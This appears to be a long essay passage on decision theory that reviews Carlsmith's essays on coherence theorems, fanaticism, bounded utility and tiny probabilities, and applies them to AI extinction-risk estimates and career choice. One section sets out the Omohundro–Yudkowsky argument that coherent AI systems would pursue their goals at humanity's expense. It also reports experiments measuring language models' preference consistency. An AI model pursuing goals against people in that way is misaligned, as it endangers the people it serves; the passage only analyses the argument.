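The Complete Class Theorem, which appears in the fourth essay, is a more awkward case for Carlsmith. It is about someone who knows how good each result would be in every possible world, but doesn't know which world she is in. A policy is a rule for what to do given what she observes. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better in one world without doing worse in another. According to the theorem, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every world at least some chance.

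Carlsmith imagines a farmer who values apples at 1 each and carrots at nothing. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields ten carrots. On a weird farm that looks the same, planting apples yields five carrots and planting carrots yields five apples. Doing nothing isn't Pareto optimal, because tossing a coin to choose a crop gives her more apples on average on either farm. Planting carrots is Pareto optimal, because nothing else does as well on the weird farm. It also maximizes expected utility for anyone who thinks the weird farm is at least twice as likely as the normal one. Planting carrots is still Pareto optimal even if the farmer is 99% sure that her farm is normal, in which case planting apples has an expected utility of 9.9 and planting carrots 0.05.

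Now suppose one of the possible worlds contains gods who will reward her as richly as possible if she sits at her desk and stabs a pencil into her eye. No other policy does as well in that world, so stabbing herself is Pareto optimal and can therefore be represented as maximizing expected utility. Carlsmith grants that this seems to work for any action, including any pattern of random twitching, as long as the possible worlds are strange enough. The madman's twitching can then be explained by ordinary desires and peculiar beliefs, without giving him peculiar desires.

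Asking people to choose between bets would expose most who tried this excuse. Someone who stabbed her own eye for the gods' sake should also be willing to bet on the gods. If she would rather bet on drawing a particular ball from a large urn, she had some other reason for stabbing herself. But if she bets on the gods every time, and all her other choices agree, she is a consistent expected utility maximizer. Carlsmith's answer about circular preferences still holds, because no utility function fits them. But someone whose choices do fit a utility function can still have absurd beliefs or desires.

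### AI and the coherence theorems

In a parenthesis, Carlsmith says that people disagree about whether these theorems help to show that advanced AI will kill everyone. He takes no side, though the dispute is part of why the theorems interest him. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that agents who violate the conditions waste what they care about, so powerful AI systems should end up looking like expected utility maximizers. The worry is that such systems would pursue their goals at our expense. Shah replied with his recipe, which he notes others had given before him. If every behaviour maximizes something, he argued, being a maximizer doesn't imply having the dangerous kind of goals. Richard Ngo largely agreed with Shah, but Katja Grace (2021) argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Carlsmith's distinction supports Shah's argument, because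 theorems that assume a chooser with preferences can't show that an AI system is such a chooser.

Elliott Thornley (2023) objects to an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse by their own preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about such strategies, and the Complete Class Theorem assumes complete preferences from the start.

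Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. She violates Completeness, and she might trade the egg and dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley proposes that she never take anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she can foresee the trades, this policy protects her from such losses without making her act against her preferences.

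Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, also tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and averaged the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with 25% if choices were made by coin toss. When these models answered open-ended questions, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

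Averaging may make the models look more consistent than they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Only 60% of the sets of choices fitted a single ranking, and 13% did so decisively. Reversing the order of presentation changed the result in 87% of cases. After averaging, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, but it matched none of the separate sets. Like the rock on the button, the models were responding partly to position. These results may depend on the subject and on the models having to answer without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found almost no circular preferences when twelve models chose between investments, although position still affected how strongly the models preferred one investment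 to another.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, come closest to asking whether such choices are preferences at all. Utilities they fitted to seven models' choices predicted further choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to try harder, but the prospect of an outcome they had favored didn't lead them to.

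## A tiny chance of something enormous

Someone who accepts option B's 1% might still turn down a one-in-a-trillion chance, even if the prize were large enough to give the gamble the higher expected utility. Carlsmith says in the first essay that people seemed to like maximizing expected utility until the probabilities became "pascalian". The word refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that any chance of eternity in heaven is worth more than any finite reward. Carlsmith thinks 1% isn't too small to act on, but he doesn't know why not, or how to tell which probabilities are. His best guess is that the answer involves a bounded utility function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be. He hadn't worked this out, and wrote that "I don't expect to like it".

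Carlsmith worries about fanaticism, the view that people should give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. He sets it aside in the second essay but shows how easily it arises. If someone will always risk what she has on a coin toss for some larger prize, the chain of tosses that led to B needn't stop at seven. If each toss doubles the number of lives at stake, a hundred tosses turn one certain rescue into a chance of about one in a million trillion trillion of saving about a million trillion trillion people. Carlsmith points out that fanaticism follows from expected utility maximization whenever utility has no upper limit, and he calls this a red flag. The von Neumann–Morgenstern proof he gives in the third essay avoids fanaticism because its utilities run from 0 to 1.

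Most people find fanaticism absurd, but Wilkinson (2020, *In defense of fanaticism*) doubts that this reaction is reliable. He cites research in which many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than a safe one, and in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people treat even a 1% chance as zero, their reactions to a one-in-a-trillion chance are poor evidence about whether fanaticism is right.

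### A utility function with a ceiling

A simple bounded function shows what Carlsmith might dislike. Let the utility of saving n lives be

u(n) = n / (n + 10,000).

Each extra life saved adds some utility, but the total never reaches 1. Saving one life has a utility of about 0.0001, and saving a thousand has about 0.091. Option B's expected utility is a hundredth of 0.091, about nine times that of option A, so this chooser takes the 1% gamble. But she will never give up saving one life for certain to get a chance of 1 in 10,001 or less, even if it is a chance of saving everyone who will ever live.

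Her cutoff depends on what she would be giving up. It also depends on whether n includes lives that she can't affect.

| Lives saved for certain | A gamble's chance must exceed | The same, if n also counts a million unaffected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 1,010,001 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 10,101 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,011 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 102 |
| 100,000 | 10 in 11 | about 1 in 11 |

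So under this function, the probability at which someone should refuse a gamble depends on how many lives she could save for certain. She can prefer a 1% chance of saving enough people to saving one person for certain, but not to saving 102. If she could save 100,000 for certain, she would refuse a 90% chance of saving any larger number, no matter how large.

The same thing happens with coin tosses. She will risk a guaranteed chance to save one life if heads saves slightly more than two. To risk saving 5,000, she needs heads to save 20,000, and to risk saving 9,999, she needs it to save nearly 200 million. No number is large enough to make her risk saving 10,000. Replacing the 10,000 in the function with a billion would only raise the number of lives at which she starts refusing every such bet.

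### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that it is hard to avoid refusing some gambles of this kind. They imagine that God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers a hundred years if she accepts another 0.1% reduction in the chance, and so on. Each swap looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them she dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

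If she is right to take every swap, her theory is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. If she refuses at some point, however large the next prize and however small the added risk, her theory is timid. The only other possibility is that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first. That violates Transitivity and exposes her to the kind of circular trading that cost the fruit trader three dollars.

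The bounded function is timid. If the tickets were for lives saved rather than years, someone with this function would make seven swaps and hold a 99.3% chance of saving ten million people. She would turn down the eighth swap, which would raise the number saved to a hundred million but lower the chance by another 0.1%. She does far better than someone who keeps swapping, but it is hard to see how she could justify her refusal to the other ninety million people.

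Rhoda's kind of caution doesn't solve this problem. Because she squares probabilities, she would give up saving one life for certain to take a one-in-a-million chance only if it could save more than a trillion lives. Without the squaring, more than a million would be enough. But if utility has no limit, some prize is still large enough for her to take the gamble.

Recklessness has problems of its own. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible payout adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every payout is finite. A reckless player would trade whatever she wins for another play, and she knows this before she starts. Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem extends beyond expected utility theory. Given some weak assumptions, every reckless theory implies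 that some gamble is better than each of that gamble's possible results. Every reckless theory also ranks any chance of an infinite prize above any finite good, as in Pascal's argument.

### Ancient Egypt

The last column of the table supports another objection to bounded functions. If n counts every good life, not just the ones she saves, then a million lives in ancient Egypt affect what she should do today. Suppose she can save one person for certain or take a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a million. With a bounded function, she should save the one if those Egyptians never lived, and gamble if they did.

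Wilkinson uses this kind of dependence to defend fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson concludes that the research is the better option even if that chance is 1 in 10^100. He admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but he thinks the alternatives are worse, because they could require a donor to study Egyptology before deciding where to donate.

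He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept one of two other oddities. Either multiplying all the stakes by the same number can change which option is better, or comparisons become extremely sensitive to tiny changes in probability. The bounded function has the first oddity. It ranks a 1% chance of saving a thousand people above saving one for certain, but it ranks saving a thousand for certain above a 1% chance of saving a million.

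She could reply that n should count only the lives she saves herself. Then the Egyptians no longer affect her choice, but the results are bad when other people reason as she does. Suppose a thousand such people can each save 100,000 lives for certain or take an independent 90% chance of saving a million. Each chooses the certain option, so together they save 100 million people instead of about 900 million.

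Some theories reject fanaticism without letting known facts about the past affect the choice. Wilkinson argues that uncertainty about the past can still affect it, because of a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. A guaranteed extra life helps the world reach a given total only if the world would otherwise fall short by less than one life. If the total is uncertain by billions of lives, the chance of such a narrow shortfall is roughly one in billions. A long shot with better odds than that and a large enough prize can therefore raise the chance of reaching every total by more than the guaranteed life does, provided that extremely high and low totals aren't too improbable.

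Under those theories, someone might therefore prefer the long shot while she is unsure what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, yet know that she would stop preferring it once she found out, whatever she found. Wilkinson thinks this strange result is even worse than having to study Egypt. The bounded function avoids this result only because what she found could change her mind.

### Ignoring small probabilities

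The most direct solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a modern version, arguing that people live only once and so don't have time for extreme long shots to succeed. Wilkinson answers that so many people make moral decisions that even fanatical choices will eventually succeed for some of them. But this answer relies on the appeal to other people's choices that Carlsmith rejects.

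A better objection is that almost any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Suppose we ignore outcomes less likely than one in 100,000. B's rescue has a 1% chance, but it could happen in 10,000 slightly different, equally likely ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance. We would ignore all of them and treat B as worthless.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the best and worst results of each gamble, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. The way outcomes are described then no longer matters, but the choice of threshold still does. If the threshold is 0.00001, a chance of 0.000011 counts in full, so a large enough prize at that chance outweighs any finite sure good. If the chance is just below the threshold, the same prize can only break ties.

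The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people must be allowed to ignore outcomes below some threshold of probability, because nobody can measure probabilities with perfect precision. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would apply to the threshold itself, so if people may ignore anything below it, they may also ignore anything below twice that, then three times, and eventually everything.

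Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for treating some tiny probabilities as zero. Evidence is often too coarse to support a definite number for a very improbable outcome, and rounding down makes sense in some of these cases. This argument is a good answer to a stranger who promises to save a trillion lives in return for a wallet. It doesn't apply to a draw from a gigantic urn, where the chance is tiny but known exactly. Carlsmith similarly says that not all cases of fanaticism involve "made-up" probabilities, so rounding down solves only part of his problem.

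### Tarsney's middle position

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to long shots but rules out both extremes. His case against full fanaticism uses gambles like St Petersburg. A fanatic will swap whatever she wins from such a gamble for a second gamble, even if the second was plainly worse from the start.

The view at the opposite extreme is that a large enough sure improvement always beats a small enough shift in probability, whatever is at stake. Tarsney proves that this view leads to circular preferences. In a simplified version of his proof, a wheel has 1,000 equally likely slots, and each gives someone 1,000 happy years. Suppose the chooser would always accept a loss of 1,000 years in one slot to add a year to every slot. She makes this trade for the first slot, then the second, and so on around the wheel, and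 considers each trade an improvement. After 1,000 trades, every slot has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,000, so she is back where she began.

Bounded utility functions are among the attitudes that Tarsney permits. They limit how much a tiny chance can be worth compared with a certainty, but they can still favour tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Suppose a colony has a 99% chance of a future with a million good lives and a 1% chance of a future with none. Someone with the bounded function above must choose between adding one good life for certain and slightly reducing the risk of a future with none. She prefers to reduce the risk if the reduction is more than about one in a million, because the extra life would matter much to her only if there were no others, which is unlikely.

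Tarsney also thinks that uncertainty about the past should guide real decisions. Nobody knows exactly how many people have lived, or how good their lives were. Even without animals, he puts this uncertainty in the billions of lives. If the value of the world is the sum of the value of the lives in it, a long shot at an astronomical prize stochastically dominates a sure gain when the long shot's probability is above a certain threshold. That threshold is roughly the sure gain divided by the spread of this uncertainty. For a sure gain of one life, it is about one in a billion, and much lower if animals count. Tarsney's earlier paper *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) also finds that dominance no longer requires choosing the long shot when the long shot's advantage depends on small enough probabilities.

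Wilkinson finds it absurd that ignorance of the past should matter in this way. But he also accepts stochastic dominance, so he can't reject the ranking. The result is useful to someone with a bounded utility function because it requires her to take many long shots, but not all of them.

Tarsney tests the idea on a choice between public health and preventing human extinction. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its most cost-effective programme saves a life for about $3,500. Tarsney assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century, a tenth of which comes from biotechnology. If $250 billion would cut the risk from biotechnology by a hundredth, each dollar would lower the overall risk by 4 in 10^17. A future of 10 billion lives per century for a billion years would contain 10^17 lives, so each dollar would save four lives in expectation.

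This depends heavily on how long humanity would last. If the risk stayed at 1% in every later century, the average future would last only about another hundred centuries. Saving one life in expectation would then cost about $25,000, much more than through GiveWell's programme. Tarsney answers that it would be overconfident to put the chance of a much safer future below about 0.1%. At 0.1%, the cost falls to about $250, but the case for acting on one small chance then depends on a second, the chance of that safer future.

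Carlsmith doesn't think dominance settles the matter either. He puts the chance that $3,500 prevents extinction and secures a great future at between about 1 in 700 trillion and 1 in 300 billion. The threshold he reaches by including animals lies between these figures, though he expects careful analysis would favour the long shot. He is more relaxed about more remote risks, and doesn't think dominance requires people to wear protective suits to work in case they are carrying a germ that could end humanity.

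### The size of a risk and the chance of making the difference

Carlsmith writes in the second essay that a career spent on preventing a 1% existential risk can be worth it. Here, 1% is the chance that the catastrophe happens if nobody prevents it, whereas in option B it is the chooser's own chance of success. For the career to make the difference, the person's work must also be effective, and the catastrophe must be one that others wouldn't have prevented anyway.

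Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people work on a 1% risk and together reduce it by a tenth. The average career then lowers the risk by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800 lives in expectation, ignoring future generations. Someone who instead gave $35,000 a year for 40 years to charities that save a life for $3,500 would save 400. If these numbers were right, a person who counts every life equally could choose the career without appealing to the far future.

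Tarsney's threshold gives a less definite answer. Suppose that preventing the catastrophe would also secure an astronomically valuable future. If uncertainty about the past amounts to a billion lives, the career dominates saving 400 people only if its chance of making the difference is better than 1 in 2.5 million. If the uncertainty amounts to ten billion lives, the chance only has to be better than 1 in 25 million. The imagined career's chance is between these two thresholds.

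Most published figures for AI estimate the size of the risk. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith divided the path to an AI catastrophe into steps, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. He raised this to more than 10% a year later, according to the summary *Power seeking AI and existential risk*. Both figures predate the release of ChatGPT. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%. Hinton also said that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

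If a 1% risk is large enough to act on, so are all of these risks, but one person's chance of making the difference might be too small. In the example above, that chance would be only one in 400,000, even with a 25% risk.

But ignoring improbable outcomes wouldn't settle whether to take the job. If the risk is 10%, neither catastrophe nor survival is improbable, and the career only shifts a little probability from catastrophe to survival. Tarsney makes the same point about voting. To dismiss the career whatever the stakes, she would need a rule against acting on small differences in probability, and a fully general rule of that kind leads around the wheel. She has to compare the difference she could make with what she would give up. Tarsney notes that published estimates of how far a given amount of money can reduce existential risk are harder to find than estimates of the risk itself, and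 probably involve more guesswork.
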